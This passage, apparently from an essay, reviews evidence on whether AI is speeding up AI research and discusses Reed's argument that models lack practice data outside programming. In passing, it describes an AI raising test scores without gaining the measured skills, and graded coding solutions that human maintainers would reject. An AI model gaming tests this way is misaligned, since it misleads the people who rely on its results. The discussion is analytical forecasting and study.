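2. Software progress depends about equally on labour and experiments. If only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
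3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure may need to be about ten.

Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about 12. Cotra fears that AI's improvement of itself could compound very quickly, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation shows steeply diminishing returns, with ten times the labour bringing only twice the progress. *My picture of the present in AI* starts from a smaller speed-up and reasons similarly. It estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast raise the overall pace by only 15–20%.

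Two critics doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would want to give them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but this doesn't address chips used for experiments. However, Tadepalli infers the increase in those chips from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it.

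In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause, which is training that rewards models for reasoning through problems step by step. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when companies began this training, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that progress across the industry became 90% faster around April 2024. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may only have been getting the same benefit later.

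METR accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the acceleration now. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons. The next year or two should make the cause clearer, because a new training method would raise the pace of progress only once, while AI research that speeds itself up should keep raising it until it meets an obstacle. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no sign of such an obstacle, but Anthropic removed that analysis too.

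### Better at research, but at what else?

An AI that becomes brilliant at AI research might still be mediocre at running a company. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An AI confined to a data centre could keep raising its test scores without improving at any of the skills the tests were meant to measure.

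Reed says programming is an exception because the internet contains the programs themselves, while for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. A model could read every biography of a president, for example, without getting any experience of winning an election. Learning more efficiently wouldn't help if there were no examples to learn from.

Companies could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts they could tell whether the simulation was right. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that pass the automatic grading on one popular test. Some information also doesn't exist yet, such as what customers will pay for a new product that nobody has offered them.

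An AI might instead learn any job quickly once it started, but Reed replies that its designers would need a wide range of real problems to develop and test that ability. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this reply, because the model learned unfamiliar games with few wasted moves, though the games gave it quick, clear feedback. Models have also become much better at mathematics without becoming good judges of research proposals, the kind of unevenness Reed predicts.

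Reed expects superintelligence to come eventually, through the slow and expensive use of AI across the economy. That route would constrain a company working in secret more than one with millions of customers, whose AI could practise in many jobs at once.
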